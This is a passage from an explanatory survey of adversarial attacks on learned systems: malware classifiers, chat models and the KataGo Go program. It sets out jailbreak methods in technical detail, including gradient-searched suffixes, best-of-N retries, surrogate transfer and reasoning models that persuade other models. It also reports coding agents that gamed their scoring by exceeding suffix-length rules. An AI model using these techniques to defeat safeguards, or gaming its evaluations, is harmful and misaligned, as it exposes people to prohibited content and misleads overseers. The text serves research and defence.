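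Skylight reported success with all of the top ten malicious programs of May 2019 and with almost 90% of a larger sample of 384. *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), an advisory from the CERT Coordination Center, which publishes reports on software flaws, puts the researchers' success rate at about 85% of malicious files and the rate in Cylance's internal tests at 50%. It adds that the bypass would take little effort at either rate.

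Cylance confirmed the problem but rejected Skylight's description of it as a "universal bypass", saying the technique got past one anti-malware component in certain circumstances. Within three days of publication, Cylance released a fix that detected tampering, checked for features that carried too much weight in a rating, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate.

Removing a feature stops attacks that depend on it, but the model still classifies files by the remaining features. The CERT Coordination Center thought these would "almost certainly" still let attackers fool the model, because similar networks had failed in the same way on images. It conceded that it knew of no public evidence on whether the structure of files makes manipulation harder. It advised keeping older detection methods running alongside the learned one.

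### What a refusal gives away

Users of a chat model usually see only text, not a score or a label. A refusal is like the label "spam" because it shows that the request fell on the wrong side of some boundary. But most chat models pick their words partly at random, so a model can refuse a request once and answer it the next time. An attacker who repeats a request can estimate how often the model refuses it and use this rate as a rough score. A request that the model refuses six times out of ten is probably closer to the boundary than one it refuses every time.

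In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) measured jailbreaks in a similar way. They collected ten responses to each input and had a second model rate each response from 0 (safe or irrelevant) to 1 (fully helpful with the harmful request). They called the average rating the jailbreak's strength and measured its success by the highest rating. If nine responses score 0 and one scores 0.9, the strength is 0.09 and the success is 0.9. A researcher who had collected a single response would most likely have recorded a failure.

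Refusals are easy to count because many begin with stock phrases, like the ones Qi and colleagues found in Llama-2, and a program can search for these without analyzing what the reply means. This shortcut can mislead attackers as well as researchers, because a reply that doesn't refuse may still be useless. Angell and colleagues found that weaker rating models often counted such replies as successful jailbreaks, which made attacks look more transferable than they were.

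A refusal that gives reasons may reveal more to an attacker than one that doesn't. If a homework assistant replies that it cannot write essays a pupil will hand in for marks, the pupil learns that the purpose of the essay may matter. A bare "I can't help with that" doesn't reveal this, but it is also less useful to a pupil with an honest question. The stated reason is only a clue, because a model's explanation of its own behaviour may be inaccurate.

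### Surrogate models and transfer

Every query to the target model takes time and may attract attention. An attacker can avoid most of these queries by developing the attack on a surrogate model, where the weights are available and programs can search for adversarial inputs. The finished attack must then transfer to the target model.

Early experiments suggested that attackers could develop an attack on one model and use it against another. In 2013 Szegedy and colleagues trained networks on separate subsets of the digit images and found that some changes computed to fool one network also fooled another. In the PDF experiments of the same year, attacks built on a surrogate worked almost as well as those built on the real classifier.

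This is probably because models trained on similar data learn similar patterns, as with the fragile features in photographs. If two companies train spam filters on ordinary office mail, both filters will learn that "meeting" is a sign of legitimate mail, so a message padded with that word may get past both. If one company's training data also included an orchestra's mail, and its filter learned to associate "bassoon" with legitimate mail, an attack using that word would work on that filter but not on the other.

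An attack program with access to only one model cannot distinguish the two kinds of pattern. Liu and Wang (2025), in *Boosting the Local Invariance for Better Adversarial Transferability*, looked for a property that would separate them in images. Moving a photograph a few pixels sideways rarely changes how a classifier labels it, but they found that moving an adversarial change by the same amount often stopped it from working. They tried shifts of up to five pixels in each direction and recorded the share of positions at which the change still fooled the surrogate. Attacks that tolerated shifts better also tended to work better on other networks, and making attacks more tolerant improved their transfer. Transfer still tended to be weak between the two main families of image network, which process pictures differently.

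Angell and colleagues ran one of the larger such studies on language models. They combined 33 kinds of jailbreak with 313 harmful requests to make 10,329 inputs, and gave every input to 20 open-weight models. The models came from three families and ranged from 500 million to 70 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training).

The researchers also measured how similarly each pair of models represents text. A model converts each request into a list of numbers, so some requests lie closer together than others. They took 10,000 harmless requests, found the 100 nearest neighbours of each one in both models, and divided the number of neighbour links found in both models by the number found in either. If 50 of a request's 100 neighbours are the same in both models, the two lists contain 150 different neighbours, and the overlap is 50/150, or about 0.33. The overlap was rarely above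 0.5.

Jailbreaks that were strong on one model were more likely to succeed on another when the two models were similar. Transfer was never weak between highly similar models, though it was sometimes strong between dissimilar ones. Similarity and transfer were more closely related among models with at least 14 billion parameters.

A correlation like this could have another cause, such as developers using the same safety examples. To test this, Angell and colleagues made some surrogates more similar to their targets by training each one only on its target's answers to harmless requests. In the pair that changed most, the overlap rose from 0.28 to 0.42. In all three pairs they tried, jailbreaks that were strong on the retrained surrogate were then more successful on the target. This held for existing jailbreaks and for new ones optimised on the surrogate.

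The attacker in this experiment prepared the surrogate without sending the target any harmful requests, so a developer watching for such requests would have seen nothing unusual. However, all the targets were open-weight models, and none was among the most capable available.

Angell and colleagues conclude that jailbreaks exploit a flaw in how models represent text, not merely gaps in safety training. Their experiment supports a role for representations more strongly than it rules out training gaps as the full explanation. Two models that represent requests similarly might also have similar gaps in their safety training, because the same unusual requests would be far from the examples each was trained to refuse.

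### From small open models to frontier models

Recent tests suggest that a small model anyone can download is often not a good enough surrogate for an attacker who wants to study a commercial one.

*Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports a test of attack images, which an attacker submits with a harmful request to a model that can read pictures. The researchers built the images using an open model with 7 billion parameters. The table shows the share of harmful requests on which each attack succeeded.

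| Target model | No attack | First older method | Second older method | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 24% | 24% | 24% | 26% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30% | 20% | 16% | 20% |

The images raised the success rate in only one of six cases, on GPT-5. Every reported rate is an even percentage, which would fit a test of 50 requests, so that rise may amount to one extra answer. On Claude the images seem to have lowered the success rate. The researchers attribute the poor transfer to the surrogate's size, since the targets are at least ten times larger and larger surrogates had done better in their other tests. They lacked the computing power to try a surrogate of frontier size, so it is unclear from this test whether size is the obstacle. Differences in training data or safeguards might also explain the result.

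Text attacks can also fail when the target model weighs words differently from the model used to build the attack. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) estimates how much each word of a request contributes to a model's interpretation of the request's intent. In one example, the verb in a harmful request contributed 21% in the model used to build the attack and 31% in the target. A jailbreak can work on the first model by drawing its focus away from the harmful words, but those words may regain their influence in the target.

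*ContextualJailbreak* (2026) developed attacks on one open model and replayed them unchanged on others. Attacks found on stronger models often worked on smaller ones, but the largest open model tested was much less vulnerable to attacks found on other models. This favours attackers who can afford to run a large surrogate. Publishing a stronger open-weight model can therefore help them even if the commercial targets stay the same.

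*Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) examines whether defenders can exploit the same asymmetry. If jailbreaks aimed at a large model also work on a tiny one, a developer could run each request through the tiny model first and check its response. In one example from the paper, a jailbreak built for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model also drew an unsafe response from OPT-125m, which is more than 500 times smaller. This example is weak evidence of a shared flaw, because OPT-125m had no safety training and so no refusals to overcome. That may not matter for screening, as long as the small model's response reveals the request's purpose.

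### How people profile a model

People who test models by hand also look for regularities, but they do it through conversation. A pupil might notice that a homework assistant apologises whenever anyone complains, becomes more talkative after praise, and refuses to write essays but not "sample paragraphs". These patterns aren't necessarily weaknesses, but the pupil can use them together to guess which approaches are worth trying.

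In May 2026 The Verge reported a claim by Mindgard, a company that sells security testing for AI systems, that it had steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 into producing forbidden material. According to AI Directory's summary of the report, *Mindgard says it tricked Anthropic's Claude into sharing banned content*, the conversation took about 25 turns and began with a simple question about the model's own restrictions. In Mindgard's screenshots, Claude first denied that a certain restriction existed, then changed its answer after the testers challenged it. Anthropic had already replaced the model as its default and did not immediately respond to The Verge.

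The screenshots are much stronger evidence that the conversation took place than that social pressure caused the failure. To test whether it did, someone would have to run many conversations of the same length, with and without the pressure, and count the failures in each group. One successful conversation also gives no attack success rate, because a reader cannot tell how many attempts came before it. A company that sells testing also has a commercial reason to publicise a striking success.

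Some experimental evidence suggests that tone and refusal are connected. Markovic (2026), in *"Drunk" AI is terrible at keeping secrets*, reports on research in which training models to imitate drunk people's writing made them more vulnerable to jailbreaks and worse at keeping confidences. However, the extra training may have contributed regardless of its style, because further training can weaken a model's refusals even when the examples are harmless. Angell and colleagues mixed refusals into the training of their surrogates for this reason. A fair comparison would need models trained for just as long on sober writing.

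Habits also differ between developers and change from one release to the next. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) tested how willing recent models were to argue for harmful positions. OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models had become less willing since earlier tests, while Google's Gemini had become more willing. A profile of one model may therefore be a poor guide to its successor, which may be less cautious.

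Many real attackers may skip careful profiling. In August 2026 the security research group Cisco Talos published an analysis of prompt logs recovered from attackers' computers. According to Convective's *AI Guardrails Don't Need to Be Hacked, Just Asked Nicely*, the group found no sophisticated encoding or trickery. Most of the time the attackers claimed to have permission, and the model complied. The logs come only from attackers whose computers investigators could examine, so they may underrepresent more careful attackers.

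## How programs search for adversarial inputs

A program can try many more messages in a day than a person working by hand, but it needs a rule for choosing the next one. Researchers usually treat the attack as an optimisation problem. They define a number that measures how close an input is to success, and the program keeps changing the input to improve that number.

### Following the gradient

To search for inputs that fool a classifier, a program can use the loss, L, a number that developers have already defined to train the network. During training, they adjust the network's weights to reduce L, which is low when the network gives the correct label a high probability. A common choice is L = −ln p, where p is that probability. If p falls from 0.9 to 0.1, the loss rises from about 0.1 to 2.3. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and changes the input to increase the loss.

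The one-step method of Goodfellow and colleagues, which grew out of their linear argument, uses the formula

x' = x + ε·sign(∇L)

Here x is the original picture as a list of pixel values, and x' is the altered picture. The gradient ∇L shows how fast the loss would rise as each pixel gets brighter. The sign function keeps only the direction, +1 or −1, and ε is the largest change the attacker may make to any pixel.

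Suppose three pixels have gradients of 0.8, −0.1 and 0.3, and ε, the most each pixel can change, is 0.01. The method brightens the first and third pixels by 0.01 and darkens the second by 0.01. Changing the first pixel has eight times as much effect as changing the second, but the limit applies to each pixel separately, so the attacker changes all of them by the full amount.

This version pushes the picture away from its correct label. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) also describes one for an attacker who wants a particular wrong label. The attacker computes the loss for that label and subtracts the step instead of adding it, which makes the wrong label more probable.

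A single step is fast because it needs only one gradient calculation. As *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) points out, its inventors designed it for speed and not to find the smallest change that works. The gradient also describes the loss only near the original picture, and after a large step the best direction may be different. Later methods therefore take many small steps and recalculate the gradient after each one:

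x_(k+1) = Π(x_k + α·sign(∇L(x_k)))

Here x_k is the picture after k steps, α is the size of a step, and Π stands for projection, which brings any pixel that has changed by more than ε back to that limit. If a pixel starts at 0.50, with ε = 0.03 and α = 0.01, three upward steps take it to 0.53. A fourth would take it to 0.54, so the projection returns it to 0.53. If the gradient has changed sign by then, the pixel moves down to 0.52 instead.

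Researchers call this projected gradient descent, although the attacker is increasing the loss. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) describes it as the standard attack for testing defences and much more effective than a single-step attack, especially against models trained to be robust.

The search can still get stuck where the score is nearly flat, as the attacking program did in the PDF experiments. Starting from several random points reduces this risk. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) describes searches that started from 100,000 random points around each example examined this way. The paper argues that attacks based on gradients are "in some sense, universal", because nearly all optimisation in machine learning relies on gradients. This is a reasonable argument about attackers' tools, but it doesn't prove that no worse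 input exists.

### Why text is harder to search

A program searching for adversarial images can brighten a pixel by 1%, but one searching for adversarial text has to replace whole tokens, because no token lies 1% of the way from "free" to "lottery". With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, there are about 10^102 possible strings of 20 tokens, and more than 2.5 million ways to replace a single token in any one of them.

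Nearly identical strings can also have very different effects. A homework assistant might refuse "write my essay" but accept "rate my essay". Nasr and colleagues say that small changes in wording can change a model's behaviour greatly and unpredictably. They still considered gradient-based attacks on language models unreliable in 2025.

Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, made such a search work well on small open models. Their method, greedy coordinate gradient, adds a string of tokens called a suffix to the end of a harmful request. It looks for a suffix that makes the model likely to begin its reply by agreeing, which means minimising

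L = −ln p(agreeing opening | request and suffix)

Suppose the homework assistant has a 4% chance of beginning its reply with "Here is your essay on the Tudors". The loss is then about 3.2. If replacing one token in the suffix raises the chance to 24%, the loss falls to about 1.4, which gives the program a measure of progress even though the assistant still usually refuses.

The opening of a model's answer is a good target because a model that begins by agreeing will usually continue. Qi and colleagues later traced this to safety training that acts mainly on the first few tokens. Zou and colleagues chose to target openings that repeat the request. Targeting a complete harmful answer would have tied the search to one of many acceptable answers. Targeting only the first word would have been too loose, because a suffix that changed the subject to jokes might also produce "Sure".

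At each step, the program uses the gradient to estimate which token replacements would lower the loss. The estimate is rough because a gradient describes the effect of tiny changes, and replacing a token is a larger change. So the program runs the model on a sample of the promising replacements and keeps the one with the lowest loss. Nasr and colleagues report that a 20-token suffix takes 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries in total.

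Zou and colleagues compared their method with AutoPrompt, an older program that picks one position at each step and tests replacements only there. The table shows the share of test cases in which each method succeeded.

| Task | Vicuna-7B, AutoPrompt | Vicuna-7B, new method | Llama-2-7B-Chat, AutoPrompt | Llama-2-7B-Chat, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make the model output an exact harmful text | 25% | 88% | 3% | 57% |
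| Get an answer to a harmful request, with a new suffix for each | 95% | 99% | 45% | 56% |
| Get answers to 100 new requests with a single suffix | 98% | 98% | 35% | 84% |

Both programs tested the same number of replacements per step, so most of the difference probably comes from letting the search change any position. Vicuna resisted harmful requests so weakly that the methods' results barely differ in its last two rows. The single-suffix result on Llama-2 is more striking, because the program had optimised that suffix on 25 other requests.

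The suffixes also transferred to some commercial models available in 2023. At least one of several suffixes worked on 86.6% of 388 requests to GPT-3.5, but on only 2.1% of those to Claude 2. Transfer improved during the first half of one search and then declined, apparently because the program had begun to exploit quirks specific to the surrogate models.

### A loop of four steps

Nasr and colleagues describe most later attacks as variations on one loop, in which a program generates candidate inputs, scores them, selects the most promising, and updates whatever it uses to generate the next ones. In greedy coordinate gradient, the gradient guides the choice of candidates, the loss is the score, and the selected suffix becomes the starting point for the next round.

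Reinforcement learning can search for adversarial inputs without the target's gradients. An attacking model writes candidate messages, each message earns a reward, and training adjusts the model's weights to make successful kinds of message more likely. For example, if one of eight messages scores 0.8 and the average is 0.2, training makes messages like that one more likely and those below the average less likely. If all eight score zero, the attacking model learns nothing, so a score that gives credit for partial success helps a lot.

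The attacking model can be smaller than its target. *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2024), a survey since updated to cover later work, describes "investigator" models trained in this way. Some with only a billion parameters succeeded against much larger models, using strategies that people could understand.

Search guided by a language model improves a pool of candidate inputs without changing the attacking model's weights. Nasr and colleagues used a genetic algorithm, which keeps the better candidates and makes variations of them, and had a language model write the variations. This wastes fewer attempts because a language model can suggest a different argument or setting, while a random change to a sentence usually produces nonsense.

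People still outperformed automated search in 2025. Nasr and colleagues tested twelve defences, and on selected scenarios from that test their search program succeeded 69% of the time, while the more than 500 participants in a competition collectively succeeded every time. A scenario counted as a success if anyone solved it, which favours a large crowd, so the comparison is weak evidence of whether a typical participant would beat the program.

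All these methods depend on the quality of the score. If another model rates the responses, the search may find a response that earns a high rating without being harmful. Nasr and colleagues therefore checked all their attacks by hand.

### Trying again

An attacker can also do without feedback and just keep trying. If each try succeeds with probability p, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in N tries is

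1 − (1 − p)^N

If each try has a 1% chance of success, the chance that 200 tries all fail is 0.99^200, or about 13%, so the attacker succeeds at least once about 87% of the time. After 459 tries, the chance of at least one success reaches 99%. A model that refuses a request 99 times out of 100 may therefore offer little protection against someone who can ask hundreds of times.

Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, measured how attack success on the leading models of the time grew with the number of tries. For each of 159 harmful requests, they made random superficial changes that left it readable, submitting one altered version after another until they got a harmful response or reached 10,000 tries. A model flagged likely successes and people reviewed them, counting any response that gave relevant information, even if incomplete.

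When asked once in plain wording, Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 0.6% of the requests. The attack succeeded on 41% of them within 100 tries and on 78% within 10,000. Against GPT-4o, it succeeded on 50% within 100 tries and on 89% within 10,000.

The simple formula doesn't fit these results. If every request to Claude had the same chance of success on each try, a 41% success rate after 100 tries would mean a chance of about 0.5% per try. More than 99% of the requests would then have succeeded within 1,000 tries, but over a fifth still hadn't after 10,000.

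The main reason is that some requests are much harder than others. Suppose each try succeeds 1% of the time on half the requests and 0.001% of the time on the other half. After 200 tries per request, the attacker has succeeded on 87% of the easy requests and almost none of the hard ones, or about 43% overall. Raising the number of tries to 10,000 increases the total to only about 55%. Each failure makes it more likely that the request is a hard one, so an attacker who has failed many times should expect a lower chance of success on the next try than the average across all requests.

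Hughes and colleagues ranked the requests by how many tries each took. The rankings were similar across models, with correlations typically between 0.6 and 0.8. This suggests that much of a request's difficulty depends on the request rather than the model.

They described the growth in the attack success rate with a power law:

−ln(success rate) = a·N^(−b)

The constants a and b are fitted to each model's results. A curve of this form through Claude's two results would give a success rate of about 62% after 1,000 tries, and each further tenfold increase would bring a smaller gain. Hughes and colleagues fitted curves to the first 1,000 tries and predicted the results after 10,000 text tries with an average error of 4.4 percentage points. Their predictions were consistently too low for the most vulnerable models.

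*Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes that the growth follows a clean power law. Averaging over requests with widely varying chances of success can produce a curve that only looks like a power law. The paper attributes other researchers' finding that success eventually grows faster than the power law predicts to the limited number of requests in their tests. In a small set, only the few hardest requests remain at the end, so the average behaves much like the simple formula for those requests. Forecasts well beyond the measured number of tries therefore depend on how many very hard requests there are, which is difficult to estimate from a small test set.

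Sending the same input 200 times is also no better than sending it once if the model always gives the same response to it. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) argues that variation between tries has to come from the inputs, or from randomness in the target or its defences. It recommends reporting the number of distinct responses divided by the number of tries. In its own main tests, the median of this ratio was between 0.97 and 1.00, so nearly every try produced a different response.

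Hughes and colleagues got most of their variation by altering the inputs. For three of the strongest models, trying 500 altered versions of a request had a success rate 3.5 to 22 times that of repeating the unaltered request 500 times. When they reran the full text attack with as little randomness in token choice as possible, the success rate fell by 0.7 to 27.7 percentage points, depending on the model.

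Few of the successful inputs were reliable jailbreaks. When Hughes and colleagues submitted them another 100 times with the usual randomness, the average success rate ranged from 15% on Gemini 1.5 Pro to 46% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They also couldn't find any clear pattern in which changes worked. The attack depended largely on luck, but it only has to succeed once to give an attacker the answer they want.

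Random changes to a request succeed in fewer tries when the attacker starts from a jailbreak that already works occasionally. One older jailbreak, used alone, succeeded on only 6.3% of requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Adding it to the random changes cut the tries needed for a 74% success rate from about 6,000 to 274.

### Models that talk other models round

The attacks above either make superficial changes or use an optimisation program to produce new inputs. A capable language model can also plan an attack and adapt it during a conversation. *Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents* (Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver, 2026) tested this with 2025 models that work through a problem in a hidden draft before each reply.

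Four models acted as attackers: DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 3 Mini and Qwen3 235B. Each attacker received one of 70 harmful goals, along with general instructions on persuasion and handling refusals. It then held a ten-turn conversation with each of nine target models, without further human help. Three models rated every reply from 0 to 5, with 5 reserved for harmful instructions detailed enough for a layperson to follow. Two of these raters, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 3, were also targets, so they rated some of their own replies.

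The study's headline success rate of 97.14% means that 68 of the 70 goals produced a top-rated reply in at least one of the 36 pairings of attacker and target. It is not the chance that a given conversation succeeds. Even if each pairing had only an independent 10% chance of success, at least one of the 36 would succeed about 98% of the time.

DeepSeek-R1 obtained a top-rated reply from at least one target for 90% of the goals, Grok 3 Mini for 87%, Gemini 2.5 Flash for 71%, and Qwen3 for only 13%. Qwen3 often revealed its plan to the target, and sometimes confused the roles and tried to prevent the jailbreak.

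The targets varied even more. For 90% of the goals, at least one attacker obtained a top-rated reply from DeepSeek-V3. The figure was 61% for GPT-4o and 2.86%, or two goals out of 70, for Claude 4 Sonnet. Even a capable attacker therefore could not reliably defeat every target of the same period.

Hagendorff and colleagues ran two control experiments. In one, they sent the harmful requests directly to the targets, and even the most compliant target gave top-rated replies to only 4.28% of them, so the conversations made a large difference. In the other, they replaced the attacker with DeepSeek-V3, which doesn't reason in a hidden draft, and only four of 900 replies received the top rating.

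They conclude that reasoning ability is essential to the attack. The second control supports this fairly well, since DeepSeek built R1 from the same base model as V3, but it covers only one model without such reasoning and only some of the goals. Qwen3's failure shows that reasoning is not enough, because an attacker also has to keep to its role and conceal its purpose.

The attackers were only partly autonomous. Hagendorff and colleagues refined the attackers' instructions through extensive testing, and an attacker given only a brief order to jailbreak the target appeared unable to do so. The attackers' persuasive strategies came mostly from the refined instructions. Someone with little skill could reuse these instructions, but the experiment doesn't show that such a person could write them. The researchers withheld them from publication.

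The ratings seem fairly sound. On a sample of 100 replies, the three models' average ratings agreed closely with the researchers' ratings, though the models often differed on the exact score. It is less certain whether the harmful instructions were correct, because Hagendorff and colleagues checked some by hand but couldn't verify them all.

"Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents" warns of an "alignment regression", in which more capable models become better at breaking down other models' safeguards. That is plausible, but testing it would require successive generations of attackers and targets. Claude 4 Sonnet's resistance suggests that safeguards might improve as quickly as attackers do, in which case the overall success rate would not necessarily rise.

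### Agents that write the attack program

In more recent work, AI agents improve the search itself. *AutoRISE* (2026) describes a coding agent that rewrites a program for generating jailbreaks. Another program tests the jailbreaks on several target models and returns a score and details of which techniques worked on which models. The system keeps or reverts each edit based on the score. The agent can change the whole structure of the attack, whereas greedy coordinate gradient can only change the suffix.

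*Claudini* (2026) applies a similar process to the successors of greedy coordinate gradient. The researchers gave agents 33 existing attack programs with their results and asked them to write a better one. The agents practised on small open models by looking for inputs that would make the models produce random strings of tokens. A random string has no meaning for the program to exploit, so good results had to come from better optimisation.

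An agent based on Claude Opus 4.6 beat the strongest conventional competitor by its sixth experiment. The comparison was demanding because the researchers had used standard software to tune the settings of the 25 best existing programs, with 100 trials for each. By its 82nd version, the agent's program had a loss about a tenth of the strongest competitor's.

The researchers then tried the new programs on Meta-SecAlign-70B, an open model trained to resist prompt injection. The goal was to make the model output one fixed, harmless word instead of following the user's instruction. The best new programs succeeded on all 50 test instructions, while the best tuned older program succeeded on 82%. The agents that wrote the new programs had never practised on this model or task. In a separate test, programs written by agents also outperformed existing ones at getting past an open safety filter.

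Most of the progress came from combining known techniques and adjusting their settings. With only greedy coordinate gradient and internet access, the Claude agent reached a best loss of 2.12, compared with 0.12 with the full library. New ideas were rare, and most were ways to escape when the search got stuck. *Claudini* suggests the experimental set-up may partly explain this, because the agents had to run a complete attack to test each idea, whereas a human researcher could test parts of an attack.

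The agents sometimes exploited the scoring. An agent based on GPT-5.5 placed the desired output in the starting input, which lowered the loss without improving the search. The shortcut also worked on new strings, but the researchers excluded it from their main comparison because they wanted better search programs. In the safety-filter test, the Claude agent eventually stopped finding real improvements and began using longer suffixes than the rules allowed. This lowered the loss on the request the agent was practising on but didn't help with new ones.

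These programs need the target's gradients, so an attacker could use them against a commercial model with secret weights only by finding adversarial inputs on a surrogate model and transferring them to the target. For Meta-SecAlign, the researchers had the weights and ran the search again on that model, so their success shows that the program carried over from the practice models, not that a finished attack did.

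## How a weak strategy beats superhuman Go programs

Most of the searches described so far are for a single input, such as an altered picture or a suffix. An attacker can also train a program that plays against the target move by move. A policy is a rule for choosing the next action. An adversarial policy is one trained to make a particular opponent fail, and it doesn't have to be good at the task itself.

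The best-documented case is an attack on KataGo, the strongest Go program available to the public, described in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023; first released in 2022). The attacking program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo on even terms, but it loses to beginners.

Even the best human players cannot match KataGo in ordinary play. In July 2026 the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat it 2–1, but he started each game with a two-stone advantage, according to The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026). Before the match, he said that beating AI in an even game was "currently impossible", according to International Business Times' *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1*.

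### The rules of Go

Two players, Black and White, take turns placing a stone on a 19-by-19 grid or passing. Neighbouring stones of one colour form a group. The empty points next to a group are its liberties, and when the opponent fills the last one, the whole group comes off the board. A single stone in the middle of the board has four liberties, so capturing it takes four enemy stones.

The game ends when both players pass in succession. In these experiments, each player scored one point for each of their stones on the board and one for each empty intersection in an area bordered only by their stones. White received 6.5 extra points for moving second.

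At the end of a game, people usually agree which stones are "dead", meaning that they could not have escaped capture, and remove them before counting. The rules in these experiments instead removed enemy stones only from provably secure areas and counted everything else as it stood.

### How KataGo chooses a move

Given a board position, KataGo's neural network assigns a probability to each possible move and estimates the chance of winning. On its own, the network plays at about the level of a weak professional. KataGo becomes much stronger when it uses the network to guide a search through possible continuations.

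The search adds one position at a time to a tree of continuations. At each of KataGo's own turns in the tree, it follows the move with the highest value of

V + α·P·√(N − 1)/(1 + n)

Here V is the average estimate of winning among the positions already examined after that move, and P is the network's probability for the move. N is the number of positions examined from this point on, n is the number examined after that move, and α is a constant.

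Suppose α is 1 and N is 101. Move A has V = 0.60, P = 0.5 and n = 49, so its total is 0.60 + 0.5 × 10/50 = 0.70. Move B has V = 0.55, P = 0.2 and n = 7, so its total is 0.55 + 0.2 × 10/8 = 0.80. The search examines B next, because B could still be better than A. On the opponent's turns, the search applies the same rule from the opponent's side. After a set number of these steps, called visits, KataGo tends to play the move it has examined most.

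Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is stronger than any human when it uses more than about 128 search visits per move. But search corrects a bad evaluation only if it reaches a position that the network evaluates correctly. If the network rates a doomed group as safe until just before its capture, it will make the same mistake in most of the positions in the search tree.

KataGo learned by playing against itself. Its developers used these games to train its network to imitate the moves that the search preferred and to predict who would win. The network therefore got little practice with positions that rarely arise when KataGo plays itself.

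### Training against one opponent

Wang and colleagues trained their adversary only on games against a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary began with random weights and learned only from its own moves, since the aim was to exploit KataGo, not to imitate it. They also changed the adversary's search so that, at KataGo's turns, it picked moves according to the probabilities from KataGo's own network. The adversary therefore planned for KataGo's likely moves, even where a better player would play differently.

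The method used the output of KataGo's network for any position the attackers chose, but not the network's weights or gradients. Anyone with a copy of a Go program could have similar access.

The adversary started with random weights and would almost never have beaten KataGo at full strength, so it first trained against an early, weak version. It moved on to a stronger version whenever it was winning more than half its games. Once it could beat the strongest network, the researchers gradually increased the amount of search KataGo used.

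The final adversary took 2,223 days of computing on a V100 graphics processor, compared with at least 15,881 for KataGo, or just under 14%. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) later revised KataGo's total upwards, which lowers the share to about 10%. The small share matters because someone with more computing power than KataGo's developers might simply train a better Go player, whose wins would not reveal any special weakness.

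### The premature pass

Training the first adversary took only 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo. The adversary secured one corner and left stray stones around the rest of the board, where KataGo was far ahead. KataGo's network then passed, as if the game were already won, and the adversary passed too, which ended the game. The adversary won because it scored its corner, while the empty points in KataGo's much larger area bordered stones of both colours and counted for neither player.

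This worked in 99.9% of games against KataGo without search. In a sample of 250 games, KataGo passed and lost 247 times. After its last move, it predicted on average that it would win by 134.5 points, when it was about to lose by 86.

Human players would have removed the stray stones and given KataGo the win. Wang and colleagues reply that KataGo's training included these rules, and that they configured it to use them and switched off its optional features for human-style play. The wins were therefore legitimate, but the weakness was narrow, since the trick stopped working once KataGo used at least 32 visits per move.

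The researchers then patched KataGo to stop it from passing while it had legal moves outside its own secure territory. The adversary lost all 1,000 games against the patched version. But the patch created a new weakness, because Go has stand-offs in which whoever moves first loses stones, so the right choice is to pass. Another adversary learned to set up these stand-offs and beat the patched program, though it lost to the unpatched one.

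### The ring

A new adversary that Wang and colleagues trained against the patched program found a different attack. In a typical game they describe, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at over 90% before the tenth move. On move 20 the adversary began building a small group that a normal player would consider dead. KataGo surrounded it with stones that joined into a ring. From move 74 the adversary slowly surrounded the ring from outside.

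KataGo could have saved the ring at any time before move 189, with moves that even a player with a few months' experience might have found. Instead it played elsewhere, and the adversary captured the whole ring and won.

In games like this one, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game. The estimate then collapsed, often just one move before the capture. The adversary's estimates were less confident and changed more gradually.

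The attack also worked on the original KataGo without the patch:

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The last row covers only 50 games, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from just under 60% to a little over 80%. A program that searches 10 million positions per move is far stronger than any human player, and a good home computer would need over an hour per move to search that many.

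More search did help KataGo. In eight of ten positions where it had made its losing mistake with 1,600 visits, it found a winning move with 500,000. But the adversary learned to set longer traps by training against deeper searches. The average number of moves between KataGo's last chance to win and the capture rose from 6.4 to 8.4. In five positions from games KataGo had lost with a million visits, it still chose a losing move with a billion.

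### Beating KataGo and losing to a novice

One of the researchers, a novice at Go, beat the final adversary. The adversary also played over 2,300 games against the public online and reached a rank of about 17 kyu, which is novice level.

The adversary therefore beats KataGo, KataGo beats the novice, and the novice beats the adversary. A loop like this, as in rock-paper-scissors, is called non-transitive. It is good evidence that the adversary exploits a specific weakness, because a program that beat KataGo by playing better Go would beat novices too.

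Rating systems don't account for such loops. Under Elo, a player rated d points above an opponent should win 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)) of their games. A 97.3% win rate would therefore put the adversary about 620 points above KataGo. At that rating, a novice would have almost no chance against it. A single rating cannot describe a player that is this strong against KataGo and this weak against people.

In theory, an idealised form of self-play leads to a strategy that no opponent can exploit. Some researchers had argued that games like Go become more transitive as players improve, which would make a loop involving KataGo especially unlikely. Wang and colleagues' result counts against relying on that argument for safety. Real self-play explores only a tiny part of the game, and an opponent can steer play into the unexplored part.

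### Other programs and a human attacker

Without further training, the adversary also won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. These rates are low, but the best human players almost never beat such programs. The adversary was at a disadvantage because its search still predicted KataGo's moves.

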